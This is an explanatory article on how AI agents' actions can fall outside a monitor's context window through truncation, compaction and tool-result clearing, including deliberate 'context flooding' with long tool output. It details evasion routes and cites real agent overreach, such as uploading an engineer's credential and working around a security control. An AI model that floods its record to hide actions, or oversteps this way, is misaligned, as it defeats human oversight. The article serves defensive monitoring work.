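# Context flooding: when an AI agent's actions fall outside its monitor's window

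## What is a monitor's window, and how can an action fall outside it?

Context flooding is a way to hide an AI agent's action from automated supervision by making the record of the agent's work too long to read. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command shell or a web browser, over many steps. Developers often have a second language model, the monitor, read the agent's record and flag harmful or forbidden actions. But a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record exceeds the monitor's limit, software may truncate it, or discard part of the text so that the rest fits, and the monitor never checks the actions in the discarded part.

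An agent that runs a test suite with long output often enough will push its own earlier actions out of the monitor's input, without anyone intending it. In context flooding, the agent, or someone steering it, deliberately lengthens the record so that truncation removes a harmful step before the monitor reads it.

### One coding job and its record

*Explore the context window*, a documentation page for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a small job from start to finish. A user reports that a site locks people out right after it renews their login. The agent reads four source files, searches the code for a keyword, edits two files and runs the tests. That makes eight steps, where a step is one action and its result. The agent then reports that the tests pass.

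Researchers define the unit slightly differently. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) defines a turn as a piece of reasoning, an action and an observation. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) counts one call to the model plus the tool calls it produces (1.2 on average). The difference is too small to affect the calculations below.

The full record is the complete stored sequence of steps, whether or not a monitor has read it. Zhu and colleagues gathered records of 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, both programs log the user's messages, the agent's visible output, every tool call with its arguments, and every result as raw text. Both encrypt the agent's reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the log has access to the agent's actions and results but little of the thinking behind them.

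Language models process text in tokens, which average about four characters in English. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) equates 8,000 characters of tool output with about 2,000 tokens. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one request. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists windows of one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for its others. Instructions, tool definitions, tool results, images and everything the model generates, including its thinking, count toward the total.

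A monitor therefore never has its whole window free for the record. For example, a monitor with a 200,000-token window might need 5,000 tokens for its instructions and 15,000 for its reasoning and verdict, which leaves 180,000 for the record. The record of the login fix, including the start-up instructions, is about 20,000 tokens long and would take up about a ninth of that space.

### Where the length comes from

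The agent wrote only a minority of those tokens. In the page's representative counts, its analysis, edits and closing summary total 2,200 tokens, while the files it read, the search results and the test output total 8,700.

Tool results also take up the most space in measurements of real agents, though their share varies. Lindenbauer and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that tool results made up about 84% of an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool results made up 56% of the context on a set of command-line tasks, and tool calls another 28%. Tool calls can take up this much space because an agent that writes a file may put the whole file inside the call. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that tool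 results took the largest share in sessions with more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

An agent can fill a monitor's window while writing very little, because the tool returns whatever the agent's command prints. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a long-running test suite that could add 30,000 tokens in a single call. Six such runs would fill the example monitor's 180,000 tokens, and the agent would have to write only about a line for each.

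Most records of ordinary work would fit easily in the monitor's window, but the longest probably would not. In the sessions of Zhu and colleagues, the median step added 875 tokens of fresh input and 214 tokens of output. The input figure somewhat overstates what the tools added, because it sometimes includes the model's previous output, sent again. Averages are more useful here than medians because a few huge results account for much of the growth. When the context grew, it grew by an average of roughly 1,800 tokens a step, and at that rate a record passes 180,000 tokens after about a hundred steps. The median session had only 15 steps that followed a tool result, but a tenth of the sessions had 135 or more, and one in a hundred had over 1,100.

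An agent's record can also grow longer than the agent's own window. When an agent nears its limit, software can replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that work can continue, which is called compaction. Zhu and colleagues detected at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and the most heavily compacted 1% of those sessions had about 33. They counted a compaction only when the context shrank by at least 64,000 tokens, so a session with 33 compactions had produced more than two million tokens, over twice the largest window that Anthropic lists. Even a monitor built on the same model as the agent could not read that record in one request.

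### Three ways to miss a step

Suppose the login job continues, and at step nine the agent copies an engineer's access credential to a shared machine where it doesn't belong. The agent then keeps working until the record reaches 300,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions a similar real case, in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness.

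If the monitor's software keeps the latest 180,000 tokens, it discards the first 120,000, including step nine. The monitor reads only the remaining tokens, which contain nothing wrong, so it raises no flag. Coverage is the share of steps in the full record that reached the monitor's input at least once. Here it is 60%, given steps of equal length and a single reading.

A monitor can also miss an action that is inside its window. Anthropic's article describes auto mode, in which a monitor checks Claude Code's riskier actions before they run. The monitor let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. Oversights can happen even with short inputs, though longer inputs make them more likely, according to Anthropic's documentation.

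A summary can also omit the step if the monitor receives the agent's working context after compaction instead of the full record. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests, the files examined, the errors and the pending tasks, but drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's simulation sets the summary's length at 12% of the text it replaces. The upload at step nine might appear only as "set up cluster access", or not at all. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many systems fold old summaries into new ones, so each round starts from text that is already incomplete. They also argue that a mostly correct summary gives a model no reason to go back and check. They were writing about the agent, but the same problems probably apply to a monitor.

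Only the cut at 180,000 tokens is truncation. All three failures look the same from outside because the monitor flagged nothing, but they need very different fixes. A stronger model may help if the monitor overlooked a step, but it can't help if the monitor never received the step. A monitor that reads summaries needs access to the originals. To tell the cases apart, someone has to save the exact text the monitor received and compare it with the full record.

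### The chance of catching a step

A short formula keeps these matters separate:

chance of catching a step = chance it is in view × chance the monitor notices it if in view × chance the response comes in time

"In view" means the step's own text reached the monitor. A summarised step counts as out of view unless the summary kept the detail that makes it harmful. "Notices" means the monitor flags the step, so the auto mode misses count against the second factor even where the monitor had spotted the danger. Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so they can be multiplied without being independent.

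If step nine is certain to be in the monitor's window, the monitor flags 90% of such steps, and the response to a flag comes in time 90% of the time, then the chance of catching the step is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the software cuts the step from the window, the chance falls to 0 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. A better monitor that flags 99% of such steps would raise the first result to about 0.89 but leave the second at 0.

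For a particular step and a fixed cutting rule, the first factor is nearly always 0 or 1. Values in between come from averaging. With 60% coverage and harmful steps scattered at random, the average chance of catching one would be 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.49. In context flooding, the harmful step's position isn't random, because whoever lengthens the record does so to put a chosen step in the missing part. Even 99% coverage gives little protection if someone chose what falls in the remaining 1%.

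The second factor needs to be reported with the false alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything would score a perfect 1. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless records (or of harmless pieces of a long record) that the monitor flags. Auto mode's results on single tool calls show the tradeoff. A fast first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second stage, which rechecked whatever the first had flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That puts the second factor at about 0.83, although with 52 cases the true value could plausibly be between 0.7 and 0.9.

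The formula fits poorly when harm is spread over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a session in which the agent worked around a security control through actions that could each look acceptable alone. For such harm, the first factor has to be the chance that the revealing steps are in the monitor's window together. Coverage does not measure this, because a monitor may receive every step once but get the revealing ones in separate requests.

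### Reading during the work and reading afterwards

The third factor depends mostly on when the monitor reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode checks each action before it runs and can block it, so any flag it raises comes in time to stop the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most individual and team plans would get this check by default. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents also reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

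A monitor that reads the record after the agent has finished can still prompt somebody to revoke a leaked credential or restore a deleted branch. Whether this happens in time depends on the harm. Revoking a credential that nobody has used yet removes the danger, but data that an agent has sent to a stranger cannot be taken back. Anthropic also uses this type of check when a subagent (a helper to which the main agent hands part of the job) returns its results. The monitor reads the subagent's complete action history, and a flag only adds a warning for the main agent.

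A monitor that reads alongside the agent without holding up its actions has little time to intervene. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, the median step took 4.9 seconds to generate text and 0.1 seconds to run tools, and the median user request was finished in 38 seconds. Such a monitor will usually be too late to stop a single quick command, though it may be in time for the next one.

What falls outside the window also depends on when the monitor reads. A monitor that reads after the agent has finished gets the record at its longest, so everything that doesn't fit is cut at once. For a monitor that reads at every step, each action is the newest text in the record when it is checked. If the monitor's software keeps the latest part of the record, the current action stays in the window and earlier background is cut, such as what the user permitted at the start. Losing that background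 is a problem because auto mode's monitor already makes most of its errors about consent. If the software keeps the beginning instead, the newest action is cut. A monitor that reads only occasionally can permanently miss steps if more than 180,000 tokens accumulate between two readings.

Rereading the whole record at every step is the obvious precaution, but it is expensive. For 100 steps of 1,800 tokens each, the monitor would process about nine million tokens, fifty times as many as if it read the record once at the end. According to Zhu and colleagues, providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for text that a model has recently processed. This discount reduces the difference in input cost to about sixfold.

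## What does software do when a transcript is too long?

When a transcript is too long for the monitor's window, what happens depends on settings that a developer chose or left at their defaults, often without considering monitoring. The model provider's API (the interface a program uses to send text to a model and get an answer) may refuse the request, or it may shorten the text and answer anyway. A library or the developer's own code may also have shortened the text before it reached the API. The effect on monitoring depends on which steps are lost and whether the program that sent the request gets any sign of the loss.

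### An honest job of 300 steps

Suppose an agent moves a company's test files from an old testing library to a new one. It does nothing wrong and hides nothing. The job takes 300 steps of 1,000 tokens each, so the full record is 300,000 tokens. A monitor with a 200,000-token window reads the record once, after the agent has finished. The monitor needs only 5,000 tokens for its instructions and a short verdict, which leaves 195,000 tokens for the record, or 195 of the 300 steps.

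Any cutting rule that fills this space with whole steps gives a coverage of 195 ÷ 300, or 65%. But the rules remove different steps:

| Part kept | Steps missing | Step 9 | Step 150 | Step 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest 195 steps | 1–105 | missing | read | read |
| Oldest 195 steps | 196–300 | read | read | missing |
| Both ends (first 97, last 98) | 98–202 | read | missing | read |

Every step is dropped under at least one of the three rules, and 15 steps (98–105 and 196–202) are dropped under two. The 65% figure is therefore of little use to anyone who doesn't know which rule was used.

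The gap does no damage here because all 300 steps are harmless. But if step 9 had been the credential upload from the earlier example, a monitor given only the newest 195 steps would have received the same text.

### Refusing the request

Anthropic's API rejects any request whose input alone exceeds the model's window. It returns a 400 error, the standard web code for a faulty request, with the message "prompt is too long". According to *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's Responses API, an overlong request also fails with a 400 error when the API's "truncation" setting is "disabled", which is the default.

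If the software refuses the transcript of the 300-step job, the monitor reads none of it, so coverage is lower than under any of the cutting rules. But the caller gets an error instead of a verdict, so nobody will mistake the result for a clean one unless the program catches the error and continues as if the check had passed.

An error also lets a developer find out that the limit is lower than they thought. In *Token Limit Exceeded Error (400 INVALID_ARGUMENT)*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user of Google's Gemini models reported that since 20 April 2026 the service had been refusing an input of 202,188 tokens because the maximum was 131,072. The user had no trouble before that date and believed the limit was over a million tokens. If the service had silently cut the input to fit, about 71,000 tokens, or 35% of the text, would have been lost. A monitor's developer in the same position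 could have started losing about a third of each record of that length without knowing it.

A monitor can also run out of room for its answer after its input has been accepted. On Claude 4.5 and newer models, Anthropic's API accepts a request if the input fits, even when the input and the maximum answer length together exceed the window. If the model then reaches the limit while writing, it stops, and the API gives the stop reason as "model_context_window_exceeded". For earlier models, the API returns an error at the start instead, unless the developer opts in to the newer behaviour.

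A monitor can therefore have the whole transcript in its window and still have its reasoning cut off before it reaches a verdict. A program that searches the answer for the word "harmful" without checking the stop reason would count the unfinished answer as a pass. A developer can avoid this by estimating the request's length before sending it, and Anthropic provides a token-counting service for this purpose.

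### Dropping the oldest items or the middle

If the developer sets truncation to "auto", OpenAI's API shortens an overlong input by dropping items from the beginning of the conversation. An item can be a message, a tool call or a tool result. If the monitor's developer sends each step as separate items, the monitor doesn't receive steps 1–105 of the 300-step job.

The caller gets no clear notice that the input was shortened. OpenAI's reference lists four reasons why a response may be incomplete: the answer reached its maximum length, the number of messages reached its maximum, a content filter interrupted the response, or someone redirected the model partway through. A shortened input isn't among them. The response does include a count of the input tokens, which a caller could compare with a count made before sending the text. Without that earlier count, the caller would have no reason to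 suspect a problem, because the answer would look ordinary.

The API makes the loss harder to foresee because it lets a developer store a conversation with OpenAI and send only what is new. The API then puts the stored items in front of the new ones, so a monitor that follows an agent this way can exceed its window on a request that contains a single short step. If the developer sent the monitor's instructions as the first message, they would presumably be among the first items dropped, and the monitor would have a long record but no description of what to flag. The API's separate field for instructions is probably a safer place for them.

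OpenAI's documentation has differed on which items the "auto" truncation setting drops. *Class Response.Truncation*, a page for an older version of OpenAI's Java library, says it drops items "in the middle of the conversation". In *Documentation issues*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quoted the same wording from the API reference and complained that it made no sense. The current API reference and OpenAI's newer documentation for its Ruby library say "from the beginning" instead. It is unclear whether the behaviour changed or only the description.

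Anyone who built a monitor based on the older wording would expect to lose steps 98–202 and keep the user's original request, which is at the start. Under the current wording, they lose the request and steps 1–105. If they tested the monitor with a harmful action at step 9, the action would reach the monitor under the older wording but not under the current one.

"Auto" may also cut text that is well within the window. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a forum thread from March 2026, a developer noticed that OpenAI's API was reducing inputs of more than about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000. Another participant confirmed this with GPT-5.2, a model that, according to a third, accepts up to 272,000 tokens of input. The test used the same 700,000 characters in several arrangements:

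- As one message, the text came to 136,406 tokens with truncation disabled and 72,002 with "auto".
- As one message of 400,000 characters and one of 300,000, it lost 5,949 tokens under "auto".
- As two messages of 350,000 characters, it lost nothing.

The longer message in the second arrangement had 77,951 tokens, exactly 5,949 more than 72,002. So "auto" was apparently limiting each message to about 72,000 tokens, regardless of the total. The API returned no error, and the developers noticed the loss only because they were comparing token counts. They didn't establish which part of the message was lost.

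These are a few users' tests of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so the behaviour may have changed. But a monitor's developer might well paste the whole record into one long message, the arrangement that lost the most in these tests. With such a cap, coverage of the 300-step job would be 24% instead of 65%.

Chat products can do something similar. Anthropic notes that interfaces such as claude.ai can manage the window "first in, first out", dropping the oldest messages first. Someone who pastes an agent's record into a chat in several parts and asks for a review at the end may get a review of only the last parts.

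Model Armor, a Google service that screens the text going into and out of language models, follows the opposite rule and keeps the beginning. According to Google Cloud, it scans only the first web addresses in the text, up to a fixed number, for malicious links. If an agent's output lists enough harmless addresses first, Model Armor won't check a harmful one at the end.

### Clearing old tool results

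Some software removes parts of steps, mainly old tool results, instead of whole steps. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that turns on when the input exceeds a threshold (100,000 tokens by default). The API then replaces the oldest tool results with a short placeholder and keeps the three most recent. The tool calls remain by default, so a model that reads the shortened conversation still has every command the agent gave.

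In the 300-step job, how much clearing tool results shortens the record depends on how much of each step is tool output. Lindenbauer and colleagues reported a share of 84%, and Nguyen and colleagues reported 56%. Clearing all but three results would leave about 51,000 tokens at the first share or 134,000 at the second, plus the placeholders. Both fit in the monitor's 195,000 tokens. The monitor would have all 300 commands but only three complete steps, so coverage is 100% if a command without its result counts as a step and 1% if it doesn't.

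The command alone is enough to identify many harmful actions. If the agent uploads a credential, for example, the command contains the file name and the destination. But if the agent downloads a script, prints it to the screen and then runs it, the script's contents are lost when the printed output is cleared. The transcript then shows that the agent ran a file called "setup", but not what the file contained.

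Missing results do not always make a monitor worse. Anthropic deliberately removes all tool results, and the agent's own messages, before auto mode's monitor reads the record. When the company tried leaving them in, the monitor performed worse on overeager actions. Without them, though, the monitor can't check where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

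A developer can also set the feature to clear the contents of the tool calls. The commands would then disappear along with the results, and the monitor would have little more than the agent's messages for the first 297 steps.

The caller does learn about this kind of loss, because Anthropic's API adds a list of "applied edits" to its response, with the number of tool results and tokens it cleared. The API makes these edits on its own servers, so the caller's program keeps the complete history, and a monitor that reads that history loses nothing. A monitor can lose content if it reads what the agent's model received, or if its developer has switched on clearing for the monitor's own requests.

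### Replacing the record with a summary

Compaction removes more than clearing does, since it can replace commands as well as results. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on the company's servers and starts by default when the input exceeds 150,000 tokens. The model writes a summary, and the API puts it in a labelled block and ignores everything before that block in later requests.

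Suppose the agent in the 300-step job uses this default. In Anthropic's example for a similar feature, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to between 2,000 and 3,000. With summaries of 3,000 tokens, the first compaction comes at about step 150 and the second at about step 297, so the agent's context ends with a summary and three original steps. If each summary is instead 12% as long as the text it replaces, as in Anthropic's simulation of a coding session, the second compaction comes at about step 282 and 18 original steps remain.

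A monitor that read only this final context would have coverage of 1% to 6%, far less than the 65% under plain truncation. Coverage also depends heavily on when the job ends. An agent that stopped at step 280 would still have about 130 original steps in its context.

The summary can also omit actions that a monitor needs to see. By default, the model that did the work also writes the summary. Anthropic's standard instruction is to include whatever would help the model continue the task, such as the current state, the next steps and what it has learned. That list doesn't include commands the agent ran without permission, which are seldom useful for the next step once they have succeeded. A developer can replace the instruction with one to list every upload and deletion, but the monitor would then depend on the agent to report its own actions.

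Anthropic lists "tasks requiring precise recall of early conversation details" among the less suitable uses of compaction, and checking an agent's record requires such recall.

The calling program can usually detect compaction. Anthropic's API returns the summary in its own block and can pause after writing it, with a stop reason that the program can check. OpenAI's *Compact conversation* describes a similar service whose result carries the label "response.compaction". But these notices go to the program that runs the agent. A monitor that runs in a separate program, perhaps one that another team wrote, won't receive them unless someone passes them on.

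Where compaction happens also determines whether the original text survives. With the server version, the caller's program still has the earlier messages. Anthropic's developer library includes a version that runs inside the caller's program and replaces the program's entire message history with the summary. A monitor then has no full record to read unless the program also saved the steps elsewhere.

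The library's version can compact a conversation that would have fit. Anthropic warns that the library may miscount tokens when the agent uses tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, because the total can include text that the tool read several times. In Anthropic's example, the library counts 334,400 tokens in a conversation that may have only 63,000. A developer who looks for compaction only in very long jobs would miss this.

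### Skipping the check

Some monitoring products have their own length limits and return a status when a text exceeds them. One example is Google's Model Armor, whose status has changed in meaning. Model Armor screens individual prompts and responses for things like malicious instructions, while the monitors discussed so far read an agent's whole record. Long texts cause the same problem for both.

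In a June 2025 version of its documentation, Google Cloud stated that if a text exceeded a filter's limit, "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned". A developer who sent an overlong text and got no match would presumably have received the same response as for a short, clean text. Google Cloud introduced a separate status for skipped detection on 28 July 2025, according to its *Model Armor release notes*.

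Under Google Cloud's current rules, as it describes them, a filter that finds a match returns MATCH_FOUND, however long the text is. If it finds nothing, it returns NO_MATCH_FOUND when the text is within the token limit, and EXECUTION_SKIPPED, with a message that the text exceeded the limit, when the text is too long. A filter that can find a match in an overlong text must read at least part of it, so in practice EXECUTION_SKIPPED means that the filter found nothing in the part it read and left the rest unread, although the name suggests that it didn't run at all.

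This is a large improvement for the caller over the 2025 wording, provided that the program handles the new status. A program that blocks a text only on MATCH_FOUND will treat EXECUTION_SKIPPED as clean.

Model Armor can return EXECUTION_SKIPPED even when a filter has found a match. To reduce false alarms, developers can set exclusion rules, which are lists of words or patterns that the filters should ignore. The service checks only the first part of a very long text against these rules. If a filter finds a match and no rule excuses it in that part, the status is EXECUTION_SKIPPED because a rule might have applied to the unchecked text, according to Google Cloud. The reason in the accompanying message is different in this case, so developers have to read the message as well as the status. Model Armor also entirely skips files that exceed its size limit.

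In Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, when the conversation is too long for the monitor, the check is skipped and the action doesn't go ahead automatically. Claude Code may ask the user to approve or deny the action in an interactive session, but if the session has no user, the action doesn't run. One message the agent can receive includes the words "was not reviewed and did not run", so neither the agent nor the user could mistake it for an approval.

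Claude Code then tries to compact the conversation so that it fits, or the user can compact it by hand. This lets the monitor work again, but compaction loses detail, because a summary presumably replaces the earlier commands. The monitor can still block an action that is harmful in itself, but it may no longer be able to connect that action with something the agent did a hundred steps earlier.

### Cuts in the developer's own code

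In every case so far, the service that ran the model or the filter had the overlong text, so it could at least in principle report a problem. That isn't possible when the developer's program shortens the record first. The whole cut can be one line of Python:

`record = record[-780_000:]`

This keeps the last 780,000 characters, or about 195,000 tokens. Python raises no error, because the expression is valid for text of any length and leaves shorter text unchanged. The program then adds the monitor's instructions and sends the result to the API. The API checks the length of the text it received, which fits the model's window, and returns a verdict, a normal stop reason and a token count that matches the text the program sent. The provider never received the other 105 steps, so it can't report that they are missing.

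Strict error handling by the provider makes no difference when the developer's own code shortens the record first. OpenAI's default would refuse the full 300,000-token record, but it accepts the shortened one. The refusal may even be why the developer added the line that cuts the text, since cutting it stops the errors. In the thread about OpenAI's "auto" setting, one participant advised the developer to avoid the setting and drop old turns in their own code. That is sensible advice for a chat program, but in a monitor it replaces one unreported cut with another unless the developer also records what the code removed.

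The line's second fault is that it cuts by character count, regardless of where steps begin and end. The cut may fall in the middle of a step, leaving a result without the command that produced it.

Experienced developers have made this kind of mistake. In *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget*, Lin describes a fault in Codex's reviewer, a model that decides whether the agent may take a particular action. If the user's messages alone exceeded the space set aside for them, Codex replaced the entire transcript with a note that it had been omitted to save room for the planned action. The reviewer then had to decide on the action without seeing the recent tool call and result that explained it. Lin says this especially affected requests for network access.

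The input sent to the model was very short, so no length check at the API could have caught the problem. The only sign of it was the note in the middle of the reviewer's input. After the fix, Codex keeps a shortened but usable record. OpenAI's documentation describes the reviewer's input as "a compact transcript" together with the exact request, so the reviewer still gets only part of the record.

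Developers may not have written the code that cuts the transcript. *ClearToolUsesEdit*, part of the popular agent-building library LangChain, imitates Anthropic's clearing of old tool results but runs inside the developer's program, so the API receives a conversation that already contains placeholders. Companies also place gateways between their programs and the model providers to route requests and control costs. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* page describes a gateway that clears old tool results itself if the provider has no such feature. Only the gateway then has both the complete conversation sent by the developer's program and the shorter, valid one sent to the provider.

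## Would a larger window solve the problem?

A larger window would solve part of the problem. Most agents' records now fit in the windows of the leading models, so a monitor that uses one of these models can read the whole record of an ordinary job. But a long-running agent's record can outgrow any fixed window. Language models also tend to use information less reliably as their input gets longer, so although a larger window makes a harmful step more likely to be in view, the monitor is probably less likely to notice it there.

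### What fits in a million tokens

Other leading developers now offer windows about as large as the one million tokens of recent Claude models. OpenAI's reference page for its most capable model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Many Gemini models have windows of one million tokens or more, according to Google's *Long context*. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, lists 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, shared between input and output.

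The table below shows how much of a record would fit. As in the first example, it assumes 5,000 tokens for the monitor's instructions, 15,000 for its answer and 1,800 for each step of the record.

| Monitor's model | Window | Room for the record | Steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 200,000 | 180,000 | 100 |
| Recent Claude models | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | 544 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 917,000 | 509 |
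| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 1,028,576 | 571 |

GPT-6 Astra has the largest window but less room than the other two large models, because OpenAI caps the input separately.

The 300-step job from the previous section, with its 300,000 tokens, would fit in any of the three large windows. Coverage would rise from 65% to 100%, and the monitor would have the user's original request as well as the latest steps. At 1,800 tokens a step, more than 10% of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues gathered would be too long for a 200,000-token window, and between 1% and 10% would be too long for a million-token window.

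A developer doesn't always get the model's full window. According to AI Toolbox, the Gemini app gives users without a paid plan 32,000 tokens, and only the two most expensive plans include a million. The 300-step record is about nine times the free limit.

Price can also keep a developer from using the whole window. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, but doubles the rate for the entire request if the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. Reading 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, while reading the full 300,000-token record costs $6. A single reading after the agent has finished is still cheap, and OpenAI halves the price for requests that can wait. But a monitor that reread the record so far at each of the 300 steps would process about 45 million tokens, which would cost roughly $530 at full price, or $57 if OpenAI's discount for recently processed text applied to everything but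 the newest step.

Anthropic charges its standard rate for long inputs on all its million-token models except Claude Haiku 5.5, which has a higher rate for inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, fast models, so a developer might well choose it for a monitor that has to run often. If the developer then cuts every record at 100,000 tokens to save money, the monitor never sees steps that would have fit in its window.

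### Records that outgrow any window

Anthropic tells developers that growing conversations will eventually approach the window's limit and recommends compaction as the main remedy. But compaction shortens only the agent's working context. The full record keeps growing, so if a monitor has to read the original steps, they can exceed its window even if that window is as large as the agent's.

A session of 1,100 average steps produces about two million tokens, and a million-token window holds about half of them. Giving both the agent and the monitor larger windows wouldn't necessarily help, since the agent could also do more work before its first compaction.

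A larger window also helps less against context flooding than against accidental loss. The length of an honest record depends on the job, so a larger window will hold a larger share of honest records, but someone who floods the record can keep adding text until the record exceeds the limit. The long test suite described earlier would fill 180,000 tokens of monitor space in six runs and 980,000 tokens in 33.

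A larger window makes flooding harder, because those extra runs take time and money and make the record look odd. But the effort required grows only in proportion to the window's size. Once the record is too long for the window, the harmful step is still left out of the monitor's input, and the monitor usually can't detect the omission.

### Accuracy falls even when the text fits

Researchers often attribute a language model's failures on long texts to retrieval, meaning the model didn't find the relevant passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can find the passage does as well with a long text as with a short one.

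The researchers split short problems into the evidence (the facts needed for the solution) and the question. They put the evidence first, then irrelevant text (essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham), then the question. Models usually retrieve information most easily from the beginning or end of a text, so this arrangement made retrieval as easy as possible. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, coding, and adding three numbers from a list of fifty.

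In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. They could then compare how often a model retrieved a problem with how often it solved it.

Accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within the models' claimed windows. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with a claimed window of 128,000 tokens, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly when irrelevant text extended them to 30,000 tokens. It recited the short versions about equally well, but its accuracy in answering the problems was 24.2% lower on the long versions.

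In one example of such a failure, a model had to find x3 given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. It solved the short version correctly. After the researchers inserted 25,000 spaces, the model worked out that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't find x3. A monitor could fail in a similar way if it noted that the user had forbidden uploads and that the agent had uploaded a file, but didn't connect the two.

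Du and colleagues then tried to rule out distraction by replacing the essays with blank space. The two small open models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. Performance also fell when the evidence was moved to just before the question, by as much as 20% for Llama. This matters for a monitor that checks each action as it happens, because the newest action is at the end of the input, after a long history.

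In the strictest version, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could use only the evidence and the question, which were still up to 30,000 positions apart. Llama's score on the coding problems fell from 57.3% to 7.3%. The researchers link such losses to a bias, acquired in training, that makes models worse at some positions than others. If that is right, better training on long texts could reduce the loss.

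The larger commercial models did better. With blank space as the filler, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and at most 8.5 points on any task, and Google's Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 to 9 points on the school mathematics. Anthropic's model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions at 30,000 tokens. Its results need caution, because its published scores for sums and coding are identical to the decimal at every length, which suggests a copying error. The researchers didn't measure recitation for the commercial models because these sometimes refused to recite long inputs. The claim that accuracy falls despite perfect retrieval is therefore supported only by results from the two small models.

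Nearly all the models date from 2024. (The text mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, but the results list Claude 3.5.) The longest inputs in the main tests were only about 30,000 tokens, a small fraction of a current window. The study is good evidence that length alone can worsen a model's performance, but it doesn't show how much worse a 2026 model would do at 300,000 tokens.

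### Losses from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) covers newer models and longer inputs. It tests 35 models whose developers have published the weights. Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza, filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it. The facts therefore couldn't have been in any model's training data, and a program could check every answer against the database. Some questions required one document, some required several, and some were about things that weren't in the documents, so any specific answer to those was made up.

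Roig tested 26 of the models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points and the mean was 12.4. Among the models that got worse, the losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, improved, from 24.8% to 28.6%. Roig attributes this to noise because the model did badly at both lengths.

For the 11 models that Roig also tested at 200,000 tokens, the mean loss from 32,000 was 23.9 points. The average hides large differences:

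| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |

GLM 4.6 was less accurate at 200,000 tokens than Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, was at 32,000. A developer who tested GLM 4.6 or 4.7 only up to 128,000 tokens would have had little warning that accuracy would collapse at longer lengths.

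GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of the questions about things missing from the input at 32,000 tokens, and to 72% at 200,000. A monitor with the same weakness might invent a permission the user never gave, or accuse the agent of something it never did. A longer input could therefore increase both misses and false alarms.

Accuracy fell most on questions that needed several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B still scored 82% on single-document questions at 200,000 tokens, but its score on questions across documents fell from 93% to 61%. A monitor faces a similar task when it has to recognise harm that an agent has spread over several steps. A large window is especially attractive for this task because it can hold all the revealing steps at once, but long inputs also reduce accuracy most on this kind of task.

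Roig didn't isolate length as strictly as Du and colleagues did. Longer inputs contained more documents, so questions that required counting or comparing also became harder because there was more to count or compare. Roig also didn't test closed models such as Claude and GPT, which many developers would use as monitors.

Even so, these losses can be compared with those from truncation. Suppose a developer has to choose between sending the monitor all 300 steps of the earlier job and only the newest 195. If harmful steps are equally likely at any position, the shorter input omits 35% of them on average. Sending all 300 steps is therefore better unless the extra 105,000 tokens reduce the monitor's chance of noticing a harmful step by more than 35%.

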